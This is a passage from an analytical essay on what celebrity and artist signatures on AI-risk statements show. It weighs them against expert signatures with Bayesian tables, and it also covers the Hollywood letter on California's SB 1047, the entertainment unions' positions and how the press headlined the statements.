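| Three independent experts | 2 × 2 × 2 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Three experts, two of whom always copy the first | 2 × 1 × 1 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| Three experts, two of whom copy the first half the time | 2 × 1.23 × 1.23 | 0.76 to 1 | 43% |
| Three independent experts and an actor who follows them | 2 × 2 × 2 × 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
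| Three independent experts and an actor who has studied the arguments a little | 2 × 2 × 2 × 1.1 | 2.2 to 1 | 69% |

The last row is for an actor who has done some reading and would be slightly less likely to sign if the experts were wrong, so his signature is weak evidence that they are right.

Real experts probably fall somewhere between judging fully independently and copying one another. Goldman points out that people in the same field are often influenced by the same colleagues. Lahno's *Challenging the majority rule in matters of truth* shows that even a majority of equally competent experts who judge independently may not be authoritative if they all rely on the same evidence. AI researchers read many of the same papers, so the hundredth researcher to sign a statement adds much less than the first.

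Readers also don't see who refused. In the example, an expert declines with a probability of 40 per cent if the claim is true and 70 per cent if it is false, so each refusal multiplies the odds that the claim is true by about 0.57. If three experts signed and three declined, the probability that the claim is true would be 27 per cent, but a reader who saw only the signatures would put it at 67 per cent.

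The pause-letter survey suggests giving expert signatures even less weight as evidence. Suppose that experts would often sign because of misinformation or job losses, whether or not superintelligence could escape control. Each expert's probability of signing might then be 60 per cent if it could escape and 50 per cent if it could not. Three independent signatures of this sort would raise the reader's estimate that it could escape from 20 per cent to only 30 per cent.

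*When experts disagree* (Coady, 2007) disputes Goldman's reasoning. It argues that opinions can add evidence even when they are not independent, that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption, and that going by the number of people who hold a view is sometimes reasonable. Followers could add evidence, for example, by choosing well whom to follow. An actor who compared several researchers and had some talent for spotting the reliable ones would be more likely to side with Bengio if Bengio were right than if he were wrong, so the actor's ratio would be above 1. But readers can't tell which actors have that talent, so it would be rash to assume a ratio much higher than the 1.1 in the table.

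Artists' independence from the AI companies is some reason to trust them. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. Readers are right to discount experts who gain from what they say, but Goldman advises preferring an unbiased expert to a biased one. Kate Bush's lack of bias would help readers much more if she also knew whether superintelligence could be controlled.

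### Influence that outruns knowledge

The critic finally argues that famous names mislead people as well as adding no evidence. *Celebrity, Democracy, and Epistemic Power*, by Archer, Cawston and colleagues, makes the philosophical case for this. It defines epistemic power as the ability to influence what people think, believe and know, and to help or prevent others from having such influence. Teachers and professors have this power for good reason, while celebrities have it because audiences sometimes believe them more than their knowledge deserves, and because people pay attention to them whatever they talk about.

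Celebrities can help spread a claim by drawing attention to it, even when nobody thinks they are authorities. In 2016 Robert De Niro encouraged people on American television to watch a film opposing vaccination. He didn't need to argue for its claims himself, because he was sending viewers to people who would.

Archer, Cawston and colleagues worry most about how celebrity influence affects democracy. Some philosophers justify democracy partly by its tendency to reach good decisions, and that justification is harder to defend if the people with the most influence are not those who know the most. Public attention is also limited, so an issue that celebrities take up can crowd out another even if nobody has decided that it matters more. Rebuttals may not help, since a scientist who publicly contradicts a film star gives the star more publicity.

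They accept that celebrity influence is not always harmful, and give #MeToo as a counterexample. The activist Tarana Burke had been using the phrase for years before actors such as Alyssa Milano took it up and made sexual harassment a major political issue. But those actors were talking about their own industry, unlike a singer who warns of human extinction. Archer and Cawston (2021) later even argue, in *Celebrity Politics and Democratic Elitism*, that celebrities' epistemic power can support the legitimacy of democracies governed mostly by elites, though with risks.

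The pandemic showed how much damage famous people can do when they are wrong. Archer, Alfano and Dennis cite an analysis of 225 false or misleading claims about COVID-19 from early 2020. Politicians, celebrities and other public figures produced or spread 20 per cent of the claims, but those claims received 69 per cent of the engagement on social media. The figures don't separate performers from politicians. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because actors who blamed the virus on 5G masts were contradicting the experts, whereas Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt signed the same text as Hinton and Bengio.

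Performers on the AI lists could mislead in a subtler way, because a reader might suppose that they had checked the science themselves, or that a question on which experts still disagree was settled. In the example, someone who gave the actor the same ratio as an expert would end up at 80 per cent instead of 67. Experiments could show whether readers of mixed lists actually make that mistake.

### Gordon-Levitt's reply

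Gordon-Levitt has answered the critics. In March 2026 the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations body, appointed him its "global advocate for human-centric digital governance", a voluntary, public-facing role. That October he was about to address world leaders at the UN about AI when The New York Times asked him why anyone should listen to an actor. According to The A.V. Club's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt, in his new U.N.-appointed role, addresses AI impact* (2026), he replied, "Don't listen to an actor," and recommended Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, the work of Yoshua Bengio and posts by people who work on AI safety. He added that he had read them, so for anyone who didn't want to, "if you want to listen to me, that's a shortcut". He thinks much of what needs to happen is communication, which is what actors and film-makers do.

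This is close to what philosophers recommend. Archer, Cawston and colleagues say that celebrities should at least do some research, and perhaps consult experts, before they speak. Archer, Alfano and Dennis go further and argue that people who receive more attention than they deserve on a subject have a duty to redirect it to those who deserve it. Usually they needn't do so at every opportunity, but in a pandemic the duty may become strict, because lives depend on people hearing the right advice. On this view, Klopp owed the public more than modesty, and could also have told the reporter which experts to ask. Gordon-Levitt did name his experts, and experiments have tested whether celebrities who cite sources are more persuasive.

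His reply has two weaknesses. First, De Niro also directed people to someone else's work, so a great deal depends on whom a celebrity picks. Levy and Varley similarly say that trespassers need a refined sense of how and to whom they should defer. Second, Russell and Bengio are eminent, but both had signed the same statement as Gordon-Levitt, and neither would lead a viewer to Vardi, who told the MIT students that "Doomsday is not upon us".

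The other weakness of the shortcut is that it covers somewhat different risks from the reading list. *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Sounds the Alarm on AI Models* (Ray, 2026) reports that Gordon-Levitt said in the same interview that people shouldn't be scared of an AI but should be concerned about those building it. He also worried about the decline of democracy and empathy, and about companies that expect to take over the whole economy. In Hardin's release, by contrast, Bengio warns of harm from malicious use and from "misalignment", which means AI pursuing aims its makers did not intend. Someone who listened to Gordon-Levitt instead of reading Bengio would hear a good deal about corporate power but little about machines that nobody can control. Gordon-Levitt did object to being asked for his greatest fear in a sound bite, though, and a short video leaves little time for technical detail.

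Archer, Alfano and Dennis also describe a role for celebrities that requires no knowledge. They compare famous people to the bells of a town clock, which make the time common knowledge. During the pandemic, Arnold Schwarzenegger could encourage people to stay at home just by being seen to do it, and his video had 13.6 million views. This works when experts have already established what people should do. It is harder to apply to superintelligence, because hardly any of an actor's fans are in a position to build it or stop building it, so the main thing they can copy is the signature.

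### Two conditions and two kinds of signatory

The case that only experts should sign is stronger for the 2023 Statement on AI Risk than for the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. Whether AI could cause extinction is a question of fact, and Grimes's signature on the 2023 statement is no evidence either way. But that statement also calls the risk a "global priority", which involves a judgement about what governments should care about, and she has as much right to an opinion on that as any other citizen.

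The conditions in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement openly mix the two kinds of question. Only experts can testify about scientific consensus, so will.i.am's signature adds no evidence about it. A few experts are enough to show that consensus is lacking, because scientists can hardly be said to agree that superintelligence will be safe while Hinton, Bengio and Russell publicly doubt it.

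On public buy-in, even Bengio was speaking only as a citizen when he said at the launch that the public should have a much stronger say. But each citizen can speak only for themselves. Gordon-Levitt claimed in his comment on the statement that "most people don't want" what the companies are building, and being an actor gives him no expertise in what most people want or in how to control an AI.

Adding more volunteers doesn't solve this, because people who sign a petition are not a representative sample. Those who would welcome superintelligence had no reason to visit the page, and those who don't care probably never heard of it. Even if all 134,015 signatures in the institute's June 2026 count had come from American adults, fewer than one in a thousand American adults would have signed.

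An opinion poll is a better guide, and the institute published one alongside the statement. Hardin reports that 64 per cent of Americans thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73 per cent wanted robust regulation, and only 5 per cent supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark concluded from the last figure that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, since the other 95 per cent must include people with no opinion and people who would accept fast development under some rules. The 64 per cent figure is more useful, and those respondents also wanted experts to have a part in the public's decision, since they wanted scientists to agree first.

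## The case that artists sign as people affected

On this view, performers and writers who sign statements about AI speak for their work, their faces and voices, and their audiences, so they do not need technical qualifications. An actor whose voice a company has copied can object without knowing how a neural network works. Pollsters likewise seek the opinions of people who may not understand machine learning, because those people will have to live with whatever the country decides.

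### Standing and expertise

This argument separates standing, the right to be heard, from expertise, which is a reason to be believed. When a government plans to dam a river, the farmers in the valley have standing because the water will cover their fields. Officials should listen when the farmers say they don't want to leave, but if the farmers say the dam will crack, officials should check with the engineers, who have the expertise. Political theorists call the general idea behind standing the all-affected principle: people should have a say in the decisions that affect them.

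Extinction would kill everyone, so being affected gives artists no special claim to sign statements about it. On that basis, Grimes had as much standing to sign the 2023 Statement on AI Risk as a plumber or a nurse. This explains why she may sign, but not why an organiser should advertise her name ahead of theirs. Artists have a stronger claim only where AI affects them more or sooner than other people.

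SAG-AFTRA, the union that represents American screen actors and other performers, argues that AI has affected its members sooner than others. Its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, wrote in a statement to the US Senate that generative AI had hit film and music early, and that the union was sharing its insights to help shape a broader discussion. Jason Winston George, an actor in *Grey's Anatomy* who negotiated for the union during its 118-day strike in 2023, said "We're the canaries in the coal mine" in The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill*.

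Comparing performers to canaries in a coal mine works only if the harm to them and the danger to everyone else share a cause, as the gas that kills the bird would later kill the miners. A fake video of an actress and a machine that escapes control have little in common technically, but both could come from companies that release products before dealing with the harm they may do. Performers have some first-hand experience of this, which is some evidence about how far to trust the companies' promises but almost none about whether researchers can control a superintelligence.

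### The Hollywood letter on SB 1047

The clearest case of artists intervening on AI safety came in California in September 2024. The legislature had passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener on the most advanced AI models, and Governor Gavin Newsom had until the end of the month to sign or veto it. The bill would have required the largest developers to adopt safeguards against disasters such as a severe cyberattack or a pandemic, share their safety plans with the state's attorney general, and keep a way of shutting their models down. The attorney general could have held them liable for harm.

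On 24 September, a group that Variety called Artists for Safe AI published an open letter asking Newsom to sign SB 1047, with more than 125 signatories from the entertainment business. The Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom* (2024) also listed the actors Pedro Pascal, Mahershala Ali, Mark Ruffalo and Alec Baldwin, the producer Shonda Rhimes, the directors Ava DuVernay and Judd Apatow, and the songwriter Diane Warren. Ramy Youssef, who had signed the 2023 extinction statement, and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who would sign the 2025 statement, signed the letter too. The bill's supporters later counted more than 180 artists on their side, according to *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*.

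The Verge called the endorsements the first organised celebrity effort to regulate AI beyond the entertainment industry's direct interests. A person in contact with the celebrities said that one of the signatories had written the letter and that many had read the whole bill.

The artists argued from the risk of catastrophe, writing that serious dangers from AI no longer belonged only in science fiction. Many leading engineers, academics and policymakers disagreed with the bill's billionaire opponents, who called such fears fantastical. For evidence the artists relied on insiders, citing a public letter in which more than 110 current and former employees of top AI companies warned that the most powerful models might soon make it easier to obtain biological weapons and to attack critical infrastructure.

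They also didn't rely on their special standing as performers. A week earlier Newsom had signed two bills to protect performers' likenesses, and they thanked him for it, but they wrote that SB 1047 was "about protecting everyone". They appealed to him instead as voters and allies, as any constituent or donor could, whatever their job. Abrams had given $32,400 to Newsom's 2022 campaign, Fonda had fought oil drilling alongside him, and several others had backed him when opponents tried to remove him from office in 2021.

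SAG-AFTRA had already written to Newsom separately, and it relied much more on its members' experience. The Verge published the letter in *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom* (2024). The union described SB 1047's safeguards against cyberattacks and bioweapons, but said it knew the dangers of AI "all too well" from deepfake pornography and the theft of performers' likenesses. It called the bill "a measured first step". This argument did not require any knowledge of bioweapons, because if the industry had failed to prevent one kind of abuse, legislators had a reason not to let it police itself on a worse one.

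The union's support also differed from a film star's because its leaders answered to about 160,000 members, most of whom were not famous. Its president, Fran Drescher, its secretary-treasurer, Joely Fisher, and twelve members of its national board signed the open letter as well. The union was following 18 other AI bills that year, mainly on replicas, deepfakes and copyright, but SB 1047 was the first it had backed that did not directly concern its own industry.

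OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and other Californian Democrats in Congress. Newsom had sounded doubtful before the artists' letter appeared. At a conference the previous week, he worried about a chilling effect on open-source developers, said he wanted California to keep its dominance in AI, and asked which risks were "demonstrable" and which "hypothetical". But he also told the Los Angeles Times that a bill like this could depend on how persuasive "the last person on the call" was, so a letter in the final week had some chance of influencing him.

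He vetoed the bill on 29 September, five days after the letter. In his veto message he accepted that the threats were real but wrote that the bill was not "the best approach to protecting the public", because any framework had to keep pace with the technology. He also objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Sean Astin, the *Lord of the Rings* actor and a member of the union's board, had urged him to sign because no other bill tried to regulate the largest models.

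On the same day, Newsom asked three academics to help develop guardrails for generative AI, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. He also ordered state agencies to expand their assessment of potential catastrophes, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024).

### What one veto can show

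The famous names did not prevent Newsom's veto, which came only twelve days after he signed two likeness bills that performers wanted. He signed them at the Los Angeles headquarters of SAG-AFTRA, the union that had helped to bring them about. AB 2602 requires a performer's informed consent before anyone uses a digital replica of them, and AB 1836 protects the voices and likenesses of performers who have died.

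| | AB 2602 and AB 1836 | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Digital replicas of performers | Disasters that the most powerful models might cause |
| Performers' stake | Direct and particular to them | The same as everyone's |
| Main industry affected | Film and television studios | AI developers |
| That industry's position | Neutral after amendments | Mostly opposed |
| Newsom's decision | Signed, 17 September 2024 | Vetoed, 29 September 2024 |

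The bills differed in too many ways for anyone to isolate the effect of the names, though the comparison suggests that performers win when they ask for protection in their own trade and lose when they ask for more. The Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA celebrates passage of California AI bill regulating use of digital replicas* (2024) reported that AB 2602 passed the state Senate by 37 votes to 1. According to Variety, the Motion Picture Association, which represents the major studios, had dropped its opposition to the likeness bills once legislators protected standard post-production techniques. Newsom might have signed those bills without actors' support, and the AI companies might have prevailed on the broader request however many actors opposed them.

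Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is only weak evidence that the letter did not help, because he could easily have vetoed the bill even if the letter had made him more likely to sign it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he had a 30 per cent chance of signing without the letter and a 40 per cent chance with it. That would be a large effect for one open letter, but the probability of a veto would still have been 60 per cent. If the letter had no effect, the probability would have been 70 per cent. By Bayes' rule, an observer who initially thought these two cases equally likely should respond to the veto by lowering their confidence that the letter helped from 50 per cent to about 46.

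The more favourable parts of the outcome are also weak evidence that the letter worked. Newsom conceded that the danger was real, but he had already said at the conference that he felt a "deep sense of responsibility" to address the more extreme concerns. A year later, in autumn 2025, he signed both kinds of bill within two weeks. The first was SB 53, a lighter safety law by Wiener that makes large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The second was SB 683, another likeness law, for which SAG-AFTRA praised him (TheWrap, *SAG-AFTRA Praises Governor Newsom for Taking Action 'Against AI Abuse'*). The artists may have helped make SB 53 possible, but so may the academics, the companies' own concessions and a year of faster AI progress.

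The person in contact with the celebrities told The Verge that a few felt Newsom "has played them" by signing the likeness bills with great fanfare so that people would think he had signed every AI bill the artists cared about. Others still trusted him. If the suspicious ones were right, their names did have some influence, since a governor has no reason to placate people whose opinion doesn't affect him.

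### Different reasons for the same signature

People who sign because AI affects them will have reasons from their own lives, and those reasons may have little to do with the text. Gordon-Levitt's comment on the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence is the clearest example. He does not use the statement's definition, and in Hardin's release he asks whether AI needs to "imitate humans" and make "zillions of dollars serving ads", while Stephen Fry calls superintelligence an "unknowable and highly risky goal" because people could not control it.

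The two actors have very different concerns, as two imaginary products show. The first is a companion chatbot, no cleverer than today's, that flatters teenagers and shows them adverts. Gordon-Levitt's complaint applies fully to it, but Fry's warning does not, and the statement would not stop its sale. The second is a superintelligence that does medical research in a sealed laboratory, never talks to the public and carries no adverts. The statement would prohibit it until scientists and the public were satisfied, and Fry would fear it as much as any other superintelligence. Nothing in Gordon-Levitt's comment counts against it, and he says he wants AI to help cure diseases.

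He has held the same position since. In a speech at a TIME dinner in September 2026, he said that the law should shut down today's AI companies because of how they operate (Dodds, 2026, *‘The Law Should Be Shutting Them Down’*). This demand is harsher than the statement's and concerns companies that already exist.

Defenders of mixed lists can reply that members of a coalition need to share a demand but not their reasons for it, and that politics would be impossible otherwise. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases where people accept the same outcome on different grounds, and he thinks much of law depends on such agreement.

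The campaign for SB 1047 supports the reply. The comedian Adam Conover made a video urging Newsom to sign, although he thought much of the talk about a robot uprising was "fluff and BS and marketing". He backed the bill because he believed the billionaires running the industry were causing real risks and doing too little about them. The National Organization for Women, which wrote to Newsom in the same month, feared the harms would fall disproportionately on women and other vulnerable groups. The bill's text was fixed, so developers would have had to follow the same rules whether its supporters feared pandemics or deepfakes.

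The reply is weaker for the 2025 statement, because someone would still have to turn that statement into law. Differences between signatories that did not matter when they signed could then split the coalition. Suppose the AI companies offered to drop advertising, keep chatbots away from children and pay artists for their work, if they could keep building superintelligence. A signatory with Gordon-Levitt's stated reasons might well accept, while one with Fry's would have to refuse. If scientists instead came to agree that superintelligence was controllable, that would answer Fry's objection but not Gordon-Levitt's.

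Newsom put the Hollywood signatories in a mild version of this position when he signed the likeness bills first. They thanked him and kept asking for SB 1047, which is a point in their favour. But they did not have to give anything up to ask, so their persistence is weak evidence of how they would respond to a real trade.

The reply hardly works for the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, which mostly expresses a belief about extinction and whose only request is that reducing the risk be a priority. If a musician signed it because AI was devaluing music, readers would be wrong to count her among those worried about extinction. The same caution applies to Team Human, whose creators gave reasons ranging from rogue AI models to misinformation. A legislator can learn from a shared demand what the signatories want, but not what they believe.

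### The unions in 2026

SAG-AFTRA remained interested in the wider question after SB 1047. Understanding AI's *An AI “tsunami” is coming for Hollywood* reported that the union organised against a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. In March 2026 the union endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, whose website shows the logos of more than forty organisations. They include labour groups such as the American Federation of Teachers and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, as well as ControlAI and Pause AI, which campaign against the race to superintelligence. SAG-AFTRA is the only entertainment union on the site.

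In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic over the dangers of AI, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, said that the technology could kill all humans within the next decade. The Verge asked Hollywood studios and unions for their views. Disney, Netflix, Amazon, Lionsgate and the other studios it approached did not answer, but SAG-AFTRA and the Writers Guild of America East did. According to an extract in the Labor Heritage Foundation's *What Hollywood Thinks About Existential AI Warnings* (2026), entertainment labour groups urged the public to stay focused on "what's already happening", which was a different emphasis from six months earlier.

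Others in the business reacted similarly that month. The Writers' Guild of Great Britain published a speech by the screenwriter Jack Thorne the day after Dario Amodei called for the AI industry to pace itself. In *Writers are facing our moment of enclosure*, Woodley (2026) gave the speech a title that describes the danger as "the destruction of our profession". Thorne compared writers to the villagers who lost their common land when English landowners enclosed it. Barmack (2026), in *What Happens When AI Goes Rogue Inside Netflix, Disney and Paramount?*, told film executives that AI might destroy humanity, "but first it might release your movie without you". Cheng (2026), in *‘Will AI Kill Us All?’ Is the Wrong Question to Ask*, wanted to talk about regulation instead.

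The unions' positions are consistent, because an organisation can want people to stay in charge of AI in the long run and still spend its time on this year's contracts, which is what its members pay it to do. In October SAG-AFTRA, the musicians' union and both American writers' guilds asked a federal judge to reject OpenAI's claim that it may train models on other people's work without a licence. They complained that the company was "appropriating the work of middle- and working-class people" (quoted in Phillips, 2026, *Entertainment Unions Step Into OpenAI Copyright Infringement Case*). The four unions do not seem to have taken comparable joint action on extinction.

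Their vocabulary can hide this difference in priorities. In one sentence, SAG-AFTRA described AI tools both as "an existential threat to our livelihood and art" and as an opportunity to amplify what its members do. Here "existential" means that people might no longer be able to make a living by acting. To AI researchers, an existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. Crabtree-Ireland combined the two meanings when he told senators that AI was an existential threat "to workers, and humans". A reader of such phrases could easily overestimate how many performers worry about extinction.

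This is awkward for organisers who want artists to sign extinction statements as people affected. When a reporter asked the artists' representatives about extinction, they talked about the effects they could already see, as one would expect from people whose authority comes from experience. That experience makes them good witnesses on replicas and lost work, but they have little to add on a danger that nobody has yet experienced.

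### The Creators Coalition on AI

Some of the artists who signed in 2025 have since founded an organisation based on that experience, the Creators Coalition on AI. The film director Daniel Kwan, the writer Lynn Renee Maxcy, Gordon-Levitt and the film-maker and novelist David Goyer founded it and announced it late that year. Kwan and Gordon-Levitt had signed the Statement on Superintelligence shortly before.

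The coalition's founders describe it as an "agnostic convening organisation", which brings the different sides together without declaring for or against AI. In HitRecord's *Announcing the Creators' Coalition on AI*, Gordon-Levitt calls the technology "super exciting" and says that creators face a threat "not from generative AI as a technology" but from the unethical business practices of many big AI companies. According to downthetubes' *Creators Coalition on AI gathers steam*, the founders had spent more than six months talking to the major Hollywood unions, guilds, studios and agencies. They acknowledged the technology's "immense business potential" but warned that hasty deployment without guardrails and shared standards would devalue creative work and erode people's trust in what they see and hear.

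Neither extinction nor superintelligence is among those concerns. Kwan and Gordon-Levitt can consistently want a prohibition on one future kind of AI and fair rules for the kinds already in use, but they have put much more effort into the rules. They signed a statement supporting the prohibition. To pursue fair rules, they set up an organisation "for the long haul", which plans to use public pressure, collective action, possibly lawsuits and eventually legislation.

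The coalition also fits the idea of standing better than a list of stars does. Gordon-Levitt invited YouTubers, podcasters and newsletter writers to join, along with the skilled workers around the artists, who have as much to lose as any actor and are far less likely to be heard. It is unclear whether so many people can agree. In January 2026 he and Kwan published a HitRecord conversation about the coalition, titled *The AI debate is fracturing the creator community*. With creators so divided about AI, the signatures of two of the coalition's founders on the 2025 statement are evidence of what those two men want, not of the profession's view.

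## Whom the press put first

Most people who heard of either statement never looked at the signatures. They read a news story in which a journalist had chosen which of several hundred signatories to mention first. The organisers had tried to steer journalists towards the scientists, but few editors put them first. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety headed its press release "Top AI Scientists Warn", and in 2025 the Future of Life Institute's release began with "Prominent Scientists" and put artists last of its four groups.

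### Thirty headlines

The tables below cover thirty headlines, fifteen about each statement, from news agencies, broadcasters, newspapers, magazines, technology sites and entertainment outlets. A story that ran in several places counts once. The sample consists of English-language stories that were easy to find, so the counts don't show exact proportions in the press as a whole.

In 2023 editors most often led with the people who run AI companies. Fortune's *Sam Altman and other technologists warn* (Bove, 2023) put OpenAI's chief executive first. Altman was also the only person named in Music Business Worldwide's headline, *100+ CEOs and scientists, including ChatGPT boss Sam Altman*. Al Jazeera's *AI poses ‘risk of extinction’, tech CEOs warn* (Hale, 2023) and DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) mentioned only executives. Roose's headline in The New York Times attributed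 the warning to "industry leaders", as did The Daily Beast's *AI Industry Leaders Issue Stark Warning on ‘Risk of Extinction’*. A Reuters story, which Insurance Journal ran as *Top AI CEOs, Experts Raise ‘Risk of Extinction’ From AI* (2023), put chief executives ahead of experts.

Three large news organisations led with experts instead: the BBC, in *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn*; National Public Radio, whose story MPR News ran as *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI* (2023); and the Associated Press, whose story KSL ran as *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts say in new warning*. Others chose words that could cover anybody important in the field, as in Zahn's *AI leaders warn the technology poses 'risk of extinction'* (2023), TheWrap's *AI Leaders Warn* and TNW's *AI poses 'risk of extinction,' warn European tech luminaries*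 (2023). The Los Angeles Times (2023) wrote of "big names in AI" and asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

| 2023 outlet | Signatories in the headline, in order | Researchers mentioned? | Demand stated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press, via KSL | "experts" | As "experts" | No |
| Reuters, via Insurance Journal | "Top AI CEOs, Experts" | As "experts" | No |
| BBC | "experts" | As "experts" | No |
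| National Public Radio, via MPR News | "Leading experts" | As "experts" | No |
| ABC News, by Zahn | "AI leaders" | No | No |
| DW | "Top AI executives" | No | No |
| Al Jazeera, by Hale | "tech CEOs" | No | No |
| The New York Times, by Roose | "Industry Leaders" | No | No |
| Los Angeles Times | "Big names in AI" | No | No |
| Fortune, by Bove | Sam Altman, "other technologists" | No | No |
| The Daily Beast | "AI Industry Leaders" | No | No |
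| TNW | "European tech luminaries" | No | No |
| TheWrap | "AI Leaders" | No | Yes |
| Music Business Worldwide | "CEOs and scientists", Sam Altman | Yes | No |
| Uproxx | Grimes | No | No |

By October 2025, press attention had shifted from the executives to Prince Harry. The Associated Press headline, *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* (2025), named only the couple, and both photographs showed them at a gala. Fortune ran the same story, by O'Brien, under a new headline that added Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak and mentioned the destruction of the world. Fortune's own report, Nolan's *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’* (2025), listed the scientists fourth. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) put a scientist second. The technology site Futurism ran Harrison Dupré's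 *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon* under the tag "Steves Unite".

A few editors did not lead with the royals. The Daily Beast's *‘Godfathers of AI’ Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* put the researchers first, as did Milmo (2025) in the Guardian's print edition, under the headline *Experts call for bar on building of superintelligent AI systems*. In Thailand, The Nation's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) made the statement sound like an industry initiative. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) was more confusing, since "AI giants" usually means the large companies and here it meant scientists such as Hinton. The Verge referred to "a laundry list of public figures". Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) named no signatories,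 but photographs of Harry, will.i.am and Bannon appeared beneath the headline.

| 2025 outlet | Signatories in the headline, in order | Researchers mentioned? | Demand stated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | Prince Harry, Meghan | No | Yes |
| AFP | "Celebrities, AI giants" | As "AI giants" | Yes |
| Bloomberg, via Bloomberg Law | Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton | Yes | Yes |
| CBS News | "Many big names" | No | Yes |
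| The Guardian, by Milmo | "Experts" | As "experts" | Yes |
| The Nation | "global tech leaders" | No | Yes |
| Fortune, by Nolan | Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, "AI godfathers" | Yes | Yes |
| The Daily Beast | "Godfathers of AI" | Yes | No |
| Semafor | Nobody | No | Yes |
| The Verge | "public figures" | No | Yes |
| Gizmodo | Prince Harry, Steve Bannon | No | In part |
| Engadget | Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry | No | Yes |
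| Futurism, by Harrison Dupré | "Power Players", Steve Wozniak, Steve Bannon | No | Yes |
| PC Gamer | Stephen Fry, Steve Bannon | No | Yes |
| TheWrap | Joseph Gordon-Levitt | No | Yes |

Researchers appear in five of the fifteen headlines from each year, counting references to "experts" and AFP's "giants". Hinton, in Bloomberg's 2025 headline, is the only scientist named in any of the thirty. The heads of AI companies led seven headlines in 2023 and none in 2025. They had not signed the second statement, so editors who wanted a familiar name could no longer use Sam Altman's and needed another.

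Four organisations appear in both tables, and comparing them removes some of the doubt about how the sample was assembled. Only the Associated Press replaced experts with celebrities, in its case Harry and Meghan. Fortune switched from Altman to Harry, though it also mentioned the "godfathers". TheWrap switched from "AI leaders" to Gordon-Levitt, and The Daily Beast from industry leaders to researchers.

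The press also used the word "experts" loosely. The BBC's first sentence counts the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind among its experts. The magazine Dazed went further, naming Grimes first among "350 experts" in a subheading to Waite (2023), *AI is an extinction-level threat, say industry leaders*. Dazed thus presented a performer as an authority, which is the mistake that critics of celebrity signatories fear readers will make.

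The shift towards celebrity in the 2025 coverage mainly favoured Prince Harry, and artists gained little from it. Seven of the fifteen headlines name Harry, Steve Bannon or both. Two name an artist, and both of those ran on sites about games or entertainment. None of the fifteen names a musician. The institute's release had advertised several artists, so reporters had their names but mostly preferred Harry or Bannon.

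Surprise probably explains some of these choices. PC Gamer's writer marvelled that Fry and Bannon could be on the same side, and Gizmodo reported that Harry and Bannon "join forces". An actor paired with an unlikely ally is useful to a headline writer, but an actor who opposes big technology companies is not very surprising on his own.

The other large difference is that only one headline in 2023 stated what the signatories were asking for, compared with thirteen in 2025. This is mostly because of the statements' wording, since "ban" fits a headline far better than "should be a global priority". But only TheWrap and PC Gamer indicated that the halt would last until safety questions were settled, and no headline mentioned public consent, the condition on which the non-experts had the most right to speak.

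### Further down the page

Four stories show how much the order changes after the headline. In the paragraph numbers below, a bulleted list counts as part of the paragraph that introduces it.

| First appearance | Roose, 2023 | BBC, 2023 | O'Brien, 2025 | TheWrap, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The statement's central text | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Never |
| A scientist by name | 4th | 7th | 8th | Never |
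| A counter-argument | 11th | 4th | 16th | Never |
| An artist by name | Never | Never | 12th | 1st |

Roose introduced the three company heads one paragraph before Hinton and Bengio. He gave unnamed sceptics a single paragraph, in which they argue that the technology is too immature to pose an existential threat. He reported that the Center for AI Safety first showed the statement to a few eminent researchers, including Hinton, and that it then circulated in the big AI laboratories, where employees added their names. Dan Hendrycks called the result a "coming-out" for people who had voiced their worries only in private.

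The BBC reported disagreement much sooner, saying in its fourth paragraph that others found the fears overblown, and went on to quote three critics. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, wrote that most AI researchers responded to such prophecies by "face palming". Arvind Narayanan of Princeton thought that the AI of the time was nowhere near capable enough for such fears to come true. Elizabeth Renieris, an ethicist at Oxford, worried more about bias and misinformation, and complained that companies trained their tools on human art and music that the tools could then imitate. Artists shared that complaint, but the story named none of them. It ended with Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, who wanted the public to "be reassured" that his government was looking at the matter carefully.

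O'Brien's story has the opposite balance. He mentioned computer scientists in his first sentence, straight after Harry and Meghan, but he quoted Harry before Stuart Russell and named Hinton and Bengio only after both. Late in the story he reported doubts, without naming anyone who held them, about companies that exaggerate what their products can do. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute answered them in the next paragraph. An Associated Press reader in 2025 thus met less opposition than a BBC reader in 2023, although the 2025 demand was far more drastic. Harry's involvement may not explain the difference, because the two organisations may have different habits.

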